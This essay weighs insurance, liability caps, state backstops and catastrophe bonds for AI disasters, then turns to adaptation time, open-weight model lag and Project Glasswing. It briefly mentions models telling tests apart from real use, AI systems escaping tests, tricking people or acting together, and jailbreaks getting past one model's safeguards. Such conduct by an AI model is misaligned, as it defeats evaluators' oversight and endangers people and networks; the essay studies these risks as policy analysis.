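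Insurers mispriced cyber cover even as the market grew. In 2020, as ransomware spread, US insurers paid out roughly 70 cents for every dollar of premium on stand-alone cyber policies, up from less than 50 cents the year before. They raised prices, and by the end of 2021 US customers were paying more than twice as much as a year earlier. Many insurers also reduced their coverage limits and required customers to have better security. Payouts fell back below 50 cents per dollar in 2022.

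Higher premiums can cause this fall even if customers are no safer. If an insurer doubles its premiums and claims stay the same, payouts drop from 70 cents per dollar of premium to 35. The recovery shows that insurers can correct a bad price quickly when most policies last only a year, but it is much weaker evidence that they reduced the number of attacks.

Other evidence on security is mixed. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had done less for security than policymakers had hoped. In 2023 Marsh McLennan, the broker's parent company, compared customers' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Companies that systematically locked down the settings on their computers were about one-sixth as likely to have an incident. This suggests that even questionnaires can help identify safer customers, which answers part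 of Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism. But careful companies probably differ in other ways too, and the comparison does not show that insurance made anyone more careful.

The hardest test of insurers' willingness to pay for a shared failure was NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in June 2017 from an update to Ukrainian accounting software. The US government blamed the Russian military and put the damage at about $10 billion. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion under its property insurance, but its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike action. New Jersey courts sided with Merck, reasoning that the exclusion concerned military action rather than an attack on a company's accounting software. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2023, and Merck settled with the remaining insurers in early 2024.

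Insurers then changed their policy wording. From March 2023 Lloyd's required its members' stand-alone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The courts had protected a customer with an old policy, but the new policies gave less cover for events that hit many customers at once. AI insurance could follow the same course, with policyholders winning the first disputes and then facing clearer exclusions when they renew.

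Shared failures can also be accidental. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Parametrix, a company that insures against cloud outages, estimated that the largest US companies lost $5.4 billion directly, and that insurance would cover only 10–20% of this. Insurers could bear their share partly because low policy limits and waiting periods left most of the loss with their customers.

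### A simulated market

If AI insurance became widely available, businesses might use more AI. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this by simulating 300 firms over 300 days. A language model decided for each firm whether to adopt AI, which of four suppliers to use and whether to insure. To generate losses, the researchers had an AI agent do office tasks, such as cleaning up files and drafting emails, and assigned a monetary value to its mistakes. They ran three pairs of simulations with matched starting conditions, one run in each pair with insurance and one without.

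| Average outcome | Without insurance | With insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI at the end | 74.97% | 84.38% |
| Bankrupt firms, out of 300 | 4.33 | 1.33 |
| Firms' total capital | $105.6 million | $107.7 million |
| AI losses left with firms | $4.64 million | $3.08 million |

The insurers also paid $4.70 million in claims. Adding this to the $3.08 million left with firms gives total insurable losses from AI of about $7.8 million with insurance, compared with $4.64 million without it. This is probably because insured firms adopted AI much sooner and so used it for longer. In this simulation, insurance left firms better off even though total losses from AI were higher.

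The result is weak evidence about real firms. A language model's choices may differ from a finance director's, and the simulation's rules partly determine the outcome. Under one rule, a simulated firm's memory of an AI loss fades when an insurer pays for it, which makes the firm more willing to keep using AI. Some of the checks that Yuan and colleagues present as validation only confirm that the firms followed the programmed rules, such as the one that lets them see three of the four suppliers at a time. Three pairs of runs can show how much chance affects the simulation, but not whether it resembles a real economy.

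The simulation also leaves out several difficulties that worry insurers. It holds moral hazard and adverse selection constant, and losses come from each firm's own tasks, which is the easiest case to pool. Yuan and colleagues cite a field experiment in Ghana in which farmers with rainfall insurance invested more in risky production. This makes the direction of their result plausible, but AI insurers have nothing comparable to the weather records that rainfall insurers have.

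### Ordinary errors and shared failures

Insurers are most likely to be able to cover ordinary errors, such as a wrong figure in a quotation or a chatbot's bad advice to one customer. These errors are frequent enough for insurers to learn from, they happen in many firms at different times, and most are small. The lack of records should matter less each year as claims build up, unless AI systems change so fast that old claims become useless for predicting new ones.

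A fault in a model that thousands of firms use is harder to insure against than a fault that affects one firm, even if the harm to each firm is the same, because many firms could claim at once. Insuring the model's developer is also harder, because there are not thousands of other developers whose premiums could offset one developer's disaster.

An insurer can partly cover shared failures by limiting the total it pays for any one cause. In the example with 1,000 firms, a $500 million limit would reduce the cost of the reserve to about $40,000 per firm, and the premium from $900,000 to roughly $130,000. But if the model failed for everyone, each firm would receive only $500,000 towards its $10 million loss. This would help a firm that needed cash to restore its systems, though it would not save one that the full loss would bankrupt.

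Such a limit also leaves the courts to decide what counts as one cause. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the leaseholder of the World Trade Center and its insurers fought for years over whether two planes hitting two towers were one event or two. The policies provided about $3.5 billion in cover per event, and the answer differed between insurers because the wording of their policies differed. An AI developer might update a model and cause errors in hundreds of firms over the following six months, some of them made worse by the firms' own software. An insurer would want to count these errors as one event so that the limit applied, while its customers would say that they had suffered hundreds of separate accidents.

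## Who should bear the largest losses?

When an insurer limits what it pays for any one cause, someone else has to bear the losses above that limit. Insurers usually divide very large losses into layers. Each layer covers the part of the loss between two amounts, so no single company has to hold enough money for the whole loss.

### A $50 billion loss in layers

Suppose an AI developer's model does $50 billion of damage to other people and the developer is liable for all of it. The figures below are invented.

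| Who pays | Part of the loss | Amount | What victims receive per dollar if only this layer is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | First $1 billion | $1 billion | 98 cents |
| Its insurer | $1–2 billion | $1 billion | 98 cents |
| Reinsurers, which insure insurers | $2–5 billion | $3 billion | 94 cents |
| Industry mutual, an insurer that the AI developers own together | $5–20 billion | $15 billion | 70 cents |
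| Investors in catastrophe bonds, who lose their money if a defined disaster happens | $20–25 billion | $5 billion | 90 cents |
| The state | Above $25 billion | $25 billion | 50 cents |

With every layer in place, victims recover all their losses. If only the developer's own $1 billion were available, they would recover 2% of their losses. If a layer is missing, the others don't make up the shortfall, because each provider has promised to cover only its own part of the loss.

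After a smaller accident costing $10 billion, the mutual would pay $5 billion, and the bondholders and the state would pay nothing. AI developers would therefore bear $6 billion between them, which gives each a reason to care how safely the others work.

### How the nuclear industry pays

American reactor owners have a similar arrangement under a 1957 law. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), each plant site must carry the most liability insurance it can buy, currently $500 million. If an accident does more damage than that to the public, the owners of all 95 reactors in the scheme share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor. A surcharge can add 5%, so the two layers together provide at most

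$500 million + 95 × $158 million × 1.05 ≈ $16.3 billion

Collecting the full second layer would take more than six years, because owners never have to pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in a year.

The owners owe nothing above $16.3 billion. For large reactors, the law only sets out how Congress would consider further compensation, and it doesn't say where the money would come from. Trout and colleagues, like many writers on AI, nevertheless describe the government as the third layer. In return for the limit, owners accept all liability for damage to the public, and they give up most of their legal defences after a severe release of radiation. Every other US property and liability policy excludes nuclear accidents, so people near a plant depend on this scheme.

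Its largest test came in 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* reports that insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and later reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages. Claims and legal costs came to about $71 million, within the $140 million that private insurers then provided, and no US accident has reached the second layer.

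A site with one reactor pays an average of about $1.1 million a year for its $500 million of cover, or 0.2% of the maximum payout. The insurers who spoke to Trout about covering AI catastrophes wanted 6–10%. Insurers' long experience with reactors presumably explains much of the difference.

After Three Mile Island, the regulator also required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance for cleaning up their own sites. Only Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual, currently sells it. NEIL doesn't cover neighbours' claims, which go to a pool of ordinary insurance companies. Writers on AI are interested in NEIL's influence on safety. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) explains that NEIL's members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practice. When one utility ignored the institute's warnings,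 the institute sent them to the utility's board and the regulator, and the chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

### Is a liability cap a subsidy?

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act say it spares the nuclear industry the full cost of its worst accidents. Supporters reply that it gives victims a reliable source of money, which they might not get by suing a bankrupt utility. The 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the Act's liability limit for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion, which would leave about $42 billion for Congress to deal with.

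Trout argues that a liability cap need not make a firm less careful, because bankruptcy already limits what it can lose. Whether this is right depends on how rich the firm is. Suppose an accident could cost $100 billion, and the law caps liability at $20 billion but makes firms insure up to the cap. A developer with only $5 billion of assets would take more account of the danger than if it were uninsured. A technology company with $300 billion of assets could have paid the whole $100 billion, so the cap saves it $80 billion. Some leading AI developers belong to companies of the second kind, and a low cap would subsidize them.

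Trout suggests that raising the cap far above $200 billion would make AI companies build less, but would not make them more careful about what they build. Even a $200 billion cap is hundreds of times the insurance cover OpenAI reportedly has.

The American scheme has made the government a modest profit, according to Trout and colleagues. This is weak evidence that the industry pays a fair price, because if disasters are rare, we would expect decades without one even if the price were too low.

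### How the United States insures against terrorism

Standard commercial policies covered terrorism until September 2001 (Hemenway, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization* (2026)). Insurers excluded it after the attacks. Construction projects stopped because lenders required the cover (Insurance Journal, *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026)), and airlines had the same difficulty. Trout and colleagues put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, including $56 billion for lives and property. They attribute most of the rest to fear, and think the loss of insurance made it worse.

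Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses, which may decline it, and the government shares the largest losses. These were the main terms in 2026:

| Term | Rule |
|---|---|
| Certification | The Treasury secretary must certify an act of terrorism that caused more than $5 million of insured losses |
| Trigger | Insured losses across the industry must exceed $200 million in a year |
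| Deductible | Each insurer first pays claims worth 20% of its previous year's premiums for the kinds of insurance covered |
| Federal share | The government pays 80% of the insurer's losses above the deductible |
| Cap | Neither the government nor insurers that have met their deductibles pay for losses above $100 billion a year |

Suppose an insurer has collected $1 billion in premiums and then faces $1.2 billion in claims. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $1 billion, or $400 million in all. The government pays the other $800 million.

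Insurers pay nothing in advance for this promise. If total losses stay below a legal threshold, the Treasury must recover much or all of its money through surcharges on later commercial premiums (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026). Taxpayers could bear more of the cost after a larger attack.

Cover did return, with about a quarter of large American companies buying it in 2003 and about 60% within a few years. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2019 report for Congress which found that the programme had strengthened the private market, though some of the recovery may have come anyway as fear faded. The programme has never paid out, because no certified attack has ever triggered it (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*).

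Ending such a programme is difficult. In a notice, the U.S. Treasury describes the purpose of the federal terrorism insurance programme as giving the private market time to stabilise and build capacity. Congress has renewed the programme four times. On 8 December 2026 it passed a fifth renewal, to 2034, and sent it to the president (Hemenway (2026), in *Extension of Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Heads to President's Desk*). An insurers' association still says that without the programme "coverage can't happen". Insurers benefit from the programme, but a government that backs AI insurance should probably expect them to say the same 24 years after its own programme begins.

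### Proposals for AI

Trout and colleagues sketch a "coverage tower" for AI catastrophes much like the one in the example. They expect losses in the low tens of billions to strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity. As a rule of thumb, they treat losses above $50 billion as more than private markets can cover, so governments would have to provide most of the money.

The developers would own a non-profit mutual, modelled on NEIL, that covers the middle layer of the tower. It could pay for safety research that no single developer wants to fund, and its members would have reason to press a careless one to improve. It would need enough independence to stand up to its largest member, which may be hard when a few rivals own it. In return for covering the top layer, the government could demand better security, more disclosure and a premium. The government could also give insurers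 summary scores from classified tests of AI models, which no private tester could produce.

In an earlier paper, Trout proposes a special liability rule for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. The law might define them by the size of the loss, the type of technical failure, or the target, such as a power grid. The developer would be liable up to a cap, without proof of fault, and nobody else in the supply chain would be liable. If victims could also sue the cloud provider and the company that used the model, several insurers would each have to reserve money for the same disaster.

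Compulsory insurance would also counter what Trout calls a winner's curse. The developer that most underestimates the danger may spend the least on safety and so win the market. A premium would make that developer pay something for the danger now, even if it believes the danger is small.

CSIS, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to design a federal backstop but introduce it in stages. Private insurers would cover roughly the first $500 million, and the AI industry would fund a pool in the low tens of billions. The government would pay only for losses above that. CSIS prefers this to the terrorism model because the industry's own money would be at risk first. The law would have to define in advance which failures count, how large the combined losses must be, and who certifies the event. Otherwise, CSIS warns, lawsuits over whether the backstop applies could take up the programme's first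 decade.

Its three other proposals would help to show whether a backstop is needed, and how large it should be:

- The standards agency NIST would run a database of AI incidents. Companies could report ordinary failures anonymously with some legal protection, as American pilots do, but would have to report severe ones in healthcare and critical infrastructure.
- State and federal officials would map which AI losses businesses cannot insure, and set a deadline for insurers to declare whether each type of policy covers AI. They would also recommend limits on exclusions. One insurer's wording removes cover for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff could strip a company of its insurance just by mentioning AI in the complaint.
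- Governments would license independent organisations to check AI systems against measurable standards. Connecticut plans to license up to five in a trial from July 2027. The non-profit that developed this idea, Fathom, also sponsored the CSIS research.

Some insurance scholars think the private market will develop without federal help. CSIS replies that the federal backstop would then never pay out and so would cost nothing. This understates the cost, because a backstop can change how developers behave even if it never pays out, and taxpayers carry the risk in the meantime.

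CSIS also says that a backstop designed before loss data exist is designed "in the dark". The terrorism programme's yearly scenario exercise, which Carpenter and colleagues want to copy for AI, could help with part of this problem. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists crash a fuel-laden cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. Each insurer works out how much of its loss falls within its deductible, how much it shares with the government and how much the government would pay. The terrorism programme itself costs only $4–7 million a year to run, and nearly all the larger insurers take part because they must. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear plants, losses passed $240 billion, more than twice the programme's cap. An AI exercise could likewise show lawmakers that a planned layer is too small. It would be less useful for a disaster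 that spreads from country to country and sets off others, because nobody would know which of the resulting losses to count.

### What a catastrophe bond would pay for

Reti and Weil (2026), in *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, propose that AI developers raise some of the money from investors through bonds. The investors would put cash into a separate company, which would keep it in safe assets, and the developer would pay them a yearly return, called a coupon. If the bond ended without a defined disaster, the investors would get their money back. If the disaster happened, some or all of the money would go towards the damage. Because the money would already be set aside, victims would not need to worry about the investors going bankrupt.

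The contract has to say exactly what counts as a disaster.

| Trigger | Possible example | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court decision | A court orders the developer to pay $1 billion | Establishes who was responsible | Victims may wait years |
| Measured event | An AI system takes control of more than a set amount of computing power | Pays quickly | The event may do little damage, or the damage may come without it |
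| Industry losses | AI-related losses at all companies pass $20 billion | No need to decide which developer was at fault | Careful developers share the cost of careless ones |

A bond could combine two of these, for instance by freezing the money after a measured event and releasing it once a court confirms liability. Hard cases would remain, and a reader of the proposal asked what should happen if an AI system tricks a person into helping it, or if systems from several developers act together.

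The likely buyers are hedge funds and funds that specialise in insurance risks. They like hurricane bonds partly because hurricanes have little effect on the stock market, but an AI disaster would probably lower AI share prices on the same day the bondholders lost their money. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset this by betting against technology shares. Other investors might demand a higher coupon.

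Reti and Weil assume that a bond would lose 2% of its value a year on average. Investors also want a reward for taking an unfamiliar risk, which they put at four to six times the expected loss:

coupon = 2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14% a year

If five developers each paid $10 million a year, their bonds could provide $350–500 million, at most 1% of the $50 billion loss. Reti and Weil think the market could reach $3–5 billion within years, so the example's $5 billion of bonds is optimistic.

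Reti and Weil also hope that the price would show how dangerous investors think AI is. But a 12% coupon could combine an expected loss of 2% with a reward for bearing the risk of five times that, or 3% with three times, or 4% with twice, and an observer couldn't tell which from the coupon alone. If nobody bought the bonds, Reti and Weil would take it as a sign that the risk is higher than developers assume, but investors might also stay away because they couldn't understand the contract. Trout and colleagues note that developers know far more about their models than investors do, so someone must still pay for a proper assessment. Differences between developers' coupons would be more informative. If two bonds had the same trigger and one developer had to pay 14% while the other paid 10%, the gap would probably reflect investors' views of the developers rather than of AI in general.

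No such bond can insure against the collapse of civilisation, because there would be, as another reader put it, "no courts, no measurement, no industry". The bond's price could also make AI look safe even if the chance of collapse were 10% a year. Investors would be no worse off in a collapse for having owned the bond, because their money would be worthless anyway, so they might accept a coupon barely above ordinary interest.

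A mutual and a state fund have the same limit. But they can cover smaller events that might come before a collapse, such as an AI system escaping from a test and damaging other companies' networks. A developer that paid for such cover would have a reason to prevent all escapes, including one that could cause a collapse nobody could insure.

### Would a government promise make developers careless?

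Governments often pay after a disaster whether or not they promised to. Japan's government had to step in after Fukushima. Trout and colleagues argue that no government can credibly say in advance that it would refuse to pay. If developers already expect a rescue, a written promise to pay may not make them much more careless, and it lets the government set conditions and charge for the risk before anything goes wrong.

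How the state charges for its cover matters. Suppose it covers the top $25 billion of losses for each of two developers. Each year, the careful developer has a 0.2% chance of using all of that cover, and the careless one has a 1% chance.

| | Careful developer | Careless developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly cost to the state | $50 million | $250 million |
| Subsidy if the cover is free | $50 million | $250 million |
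| Subsidy if both pay $150 million | –$100 million | $100 million |
| Subsidy if each pays its expected cost | None | None |

Free state cover gives a careless developer with a 1% chance of causing a very large loss five times as much help as a careful one with a 0.2% chance. A flat fee covers the state's costs but, like a flat insurance premium, charges both developers the same. Charging each developer its expected cost avoids this, but requires officials to tell a 0.2% chance from a 1% chance, which nobody can do reliably. Officials might manage to rank developers by their test results and security, which would at least let them charge riskier developers more.

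The terrorism programme instead collects its money afterwards, through surcharges on businesses in general. That is reasonable when the businesses were targets, but after an AI disaster the same rule would make shops and hospitals that had nothing to do with it pay part of the bill. Trout and colleagues call the programme a straight subsidy and cite evidence that it has produced moral hazard.

An AI backstop could compensate victims without rescuing the developer. If the government pays the victims and then claims what it can from the developer, the developer's owners can still lose everything. If it instead pays on the developer's behalf and lets the company keep operating, the owners are much safer than they would be without a backstop. The government could also leave a fifth of the top layer with the industry, as the terrorism programme does with insurers. In the example, developers would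 then owe another $5 billion.

### Where reactors and terrorism are poor guides

*Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the closest parallel to advanced AI, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. CSIS is more doubtful about the comparison. The United States has roughly a hundred commercial reactors, all in known places and under one regulator, and an accident happens at one of them. A fault in an AI model could cause losses at thousands of organisations in different industries, with no shared regulator to establish that the losses had the same cause.

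The small number of AI companies is also a problem. A $15 billion pool costs the owners of 95 reactors about $158 million per reactor. Five AI developers would owe $3 billion each for the same pool, or $3.75 billion if the one that caused the disaster was bankrupt. They would have to pay just as customers and investors were losing confidence in AI. If all five used similar methods, regulators might also suspend their sales while investigators looked for the fault.

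Making one party liable is also harder for AI than for nuclear power. A reactor's owner controls the reactor, but the developer of an open-weight model doesn't control its copies, and strangers may have removed their safeguards. Making only the developer liable would spare the person who changed the model, while excusing the developer might leave victims with nobody worth suing.

Terrorism is closer to AI in that insurers have little useful history for either. But the American programme pays only for certified acts of terrorism, so it would not cover a model that failed by accident. The think tank FDD (2026) makes a similar point about cyber insurance, where terrorism is probably a small part of what companies want to insure, and asks for a separate federal programme. Cheap terrorism cover probably has little effect on the number of attacks, because the owner of an office tower can do little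 to stop a plot. Cheap cover is more dangerous for AI because developers can do a great deal to prevent their own accidents.

Both American schemes are national, whereas a faulty model could do most of its damage abroad. Some nuclear treaties cover damage across borders. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) describes the Paris Convention, under which private insurance provides at least €700 million after an accident, the country responsible at least €500 million, and the member states together at least €300 million. A similar treaty for AI would require the countries where developers are based to pay for harm elsewhere. Countries would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident.

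## Is there enough time to adapt?

How much insurers and state funds have to pay after an AI disaster depends partly on whether defenders can prepare before a dangerous capability reaches the people who would misuse it. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, builds a strategy around the time available to prepare in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues that terrorists or criminals could one day use AI to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon. But she thinks that trying to keep models capable of this from them permanently would require ever more surveillance and still fail.

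### Delay instead of denial

Like Bernardi and colleagues, Toner argues that it is easier for governments to restrict the most advanced models, which few companies can afford to build, than a fixed capability, which keeps getting cheaper. The first model able to help a novice attack the grid may need a world-class computing cluster, but a similar model can often run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI gives a 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer chips match a frontier model's performance within a year.

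Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could begin by watching enrichment plants, but they would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

A delay is still useful if people prepare during it. Toner's *adaptation buffer* begins when experts can clearly see what attackers will soon be able to do, and ends when that capability is widely available. Developers can make the buffer longer by keeping new models private for a time. Researchers can make it start earlier by improving forecasts, for instance with trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a bioweapon.

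Let W be the warning time, from the first clear sign of a capability to the first model that has it. Let D be the delay between that model and one that anyone can run, and T the time needed to choose a defence and get it to the people who need it. The defence is ready in time if

W + D > T

Critical security updates take about 16 months to reach hospital equipment. If D is six months, someone has to see the danger coming ten months before the first model has the capability. If hospitals halved that time to eight months, two months' warning would be enough. A late defence would still stop the attacks that come after it.

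Early warning is hard to get. Bengio and colleagues report that models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so tests before release may miss dangerous capabilities. They also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected.

Toner doesn't promise that the strategy will succeed. Several threats might arrive within a few years of each other, during economic and political upheaval. Someone might also find a way to make already-downloaded models much better at hacking, which would end the buffer overnight. She does not extend the argument to loss of control, since people have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but none of dealing with machines more capable than themselves.

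### How far behind are open-weight models?

D is easiest to measure for open-weight models, because anyone can run one as soon as it is released. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag from the day a publicly available closed model first matched its score on a general index. On 3 December 2026 the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released in November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. Four earlier or rival releases were 71 to 175 days behind at launch.

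The lag seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, base their estimate on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested earlier models on hacking tasks and simulated company networks. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) put the gap in July at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. AISI couldn't say then whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models had made that spring. Five months later, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model equalled a closed one from June on three new simulated networks. The gap had broadly held, so defenders had about as much time as before to prepare, but for a more capable model.

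The measured lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can prepare their models for tests they have seen. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measured models by the length of the tasks they can complete and put the lag at about 4.4 months. In its data, that length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in less than a year, although AISI's December result shows no sign of this in hacking.

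None of these figures exactly measures D in the inequality. Raschka notes that laboratories may reach a given score privately before they release anything, which gives defenders more time if the laboratory tells them. But the delay isn't the same for every attacker, and a well-funded rival, such as a hostile government, may be much closer behind the leading laboratory than the open models are. Tangermann (2026), in *AI Labs Have Reportedly Made a Breakthrough That Threatens Today’s Encryption*, relays a report that Anthropic had known since at least October of a weakness in elliptic curve cryptography, and that OpenAI replicated the finding in November.

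Developers can lengthen D, but so far only slightly. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners and held back the weights for two weeks. Two weeks is about 3% of the 16 months a hospital needs for each update.

### How long do defences take?

The times below come from different kinds of evidence. Some are records of what happened, while others are deadlines or plans.

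| Defence | Time | When the work can start |
|---|---|---|
| Patching important control systems on the North American grid | 35 days to assess a fix, then 35 to install it or write a plan for managing without it (a rule) | When the fix exists |
| Critical updates to hospital equipment | 491 days on average | When the fix exists |
| New encryption at Anthropic and OpenAI | Up to about 9 months (planned) | Now |
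| New encryption everywhere | 11 years, from 2024 to 2035 (official deadlines) | Now |
| First authorised Covid-19 vaccine | 11 months | When scientists have the pathogen's genetic sequence |
| Covid-19 vaccines for most people in low-income countries | More than 2 years | When scientists have the pathogen's genetic sequence |
| Doubling 3M's output of N95 masks in 2020 | About 2 months, then up to a year to double it again (planned) | At any time |

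The last column matters as much as the times. A hospital can't install a fix for a flaw that nobody has found, but it can use an early warning to reduce T for every later fix, for instance by listing its equipment, separating old machines from the internet and agreeing with manufacturers on who installs updates. Similarly, a government can't make a vaccine against a virus that doesn't exist yet, but it can build factories, pay for broader vaccines and stockpile masks.

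Encryption is different because the replacement is already available. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that the US standards agency published the first of the new standards in 2024, two years before the NSA's warning. Organisations that moved early had two more years to switch than those that waited for proof of a weakness, which now have to hurry and may not know how long they have.

Covid-19 showed that distribution can lag far behind invention. China released the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. At the end of 2021, about nine in ten people in low-income countries had still not received a dose. A country that measured T by the arrival of the first vaccine would have badly underestimated it.

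### Giving defenders a head start

Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched on 7 April 2026, is the largest attempt so far to use an adaptation buffer. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and write working attacks, so the company gave it to selected defenders instead of the general public. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the partners. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, when the company invited about 150 more organisations. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds (The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026)).

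The number of confirmed repairs is far smaller. Outsiders can follow only the part of the project in which Anthropic itself searches open-source software and reports what it finds.

| Open-source flaws | Late May 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Found by Anthropic's model | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Known to be fixed | 97 | 217 |

By May, Anthropic had told maintainers about only 1,596 of these flaws, in 281 projects, according to a copy of its dashboard posted by Openwall (2026). Maintainers had therefore fixed about 6% of the flaws they knew about, and more than nine in ten of the flaws the model had found had yet to be reported to them. The November figures come from the security company VulnCheck, whose *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also reports that the list had gained nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since September.

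This count probably understates the benefit. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that it omits whatever companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Some open-source maintainers also release fixes without announcing them. But not every finding is worth fixing. VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates and 419 withdrawals, and the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

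In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) replies in effect that publishing details before users have updated would put them at risk. That is a good reason for secrecy, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the partners' repairs, which may be most of what the project achieved.

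Anthropic says the bottleneck is people. Someone has to judge each report, design a fix and get it to users. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time, according to a passage quoted on longform.social. Finding flaws faster doesn't help much if T depends on how much free time volunteers have.

Firefox fared better. Its developer, Mozilla, shipped 14 months' worth of fixes in 30 days, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla has paid engineers, and the browser can update itself. Mozilla had also changed the browser's design to block a whole type of attack, and its *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* reports that the model's attempts at this type of attack failed. Such redesigns are probably a better use of a head start than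 fixing thousands of flaws one at a time, because they also stop attacks nobody has thought of yet.

The head start lasted about five months. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that a comparable open-weight model had arrived by September. In their tests, simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work at Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but AISI also found that safeguards barely impeded its own tests of earlier open models.

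No catastrophe followed immediately. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert had argued that even releasing Mythos openly in April would have been more or less fine, since more than a month with GLM-5.3 had changed little. By the end of October, after a run of critical flaws that some called "Black October", he was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026), he largely stands by the argument but is nervous about it and doubts that "fine" is the right word. He also notes that an attacker who finds a flaw still has to reach a victim. A month or two without a catastrophe is some evidence against the most alarming forecasts, but little evidence about the risk to hospital equipment that will go without today's fixes until 2028.

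### When speed causes harm

Publishing a security fix can put users at risk, because the code shows attackers where the flaw was and users remain exposed until they install the update. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, gave GLM-5.3 security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet shipped to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the victim. Project Glasswing's early access does not shorten the time between publishing a fix and installing it, which is the period that matters for these attacks.

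Rules on disclosure are also getting stricter. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, will publish the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it, fixed or not. It will cut the deadline to 30 days in 2028 (Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*). By putting pressure on software companies, the deadline may reduce T. But a hospital that takes 491 days to install updates would be exposed for longer after the details became public.

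Installing fixes in a hurry can also break systems. Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes…* that the government and the companies saw no evidence of a cyberattack or of a link between the failures. Microsoft said AI had not caused its outage.

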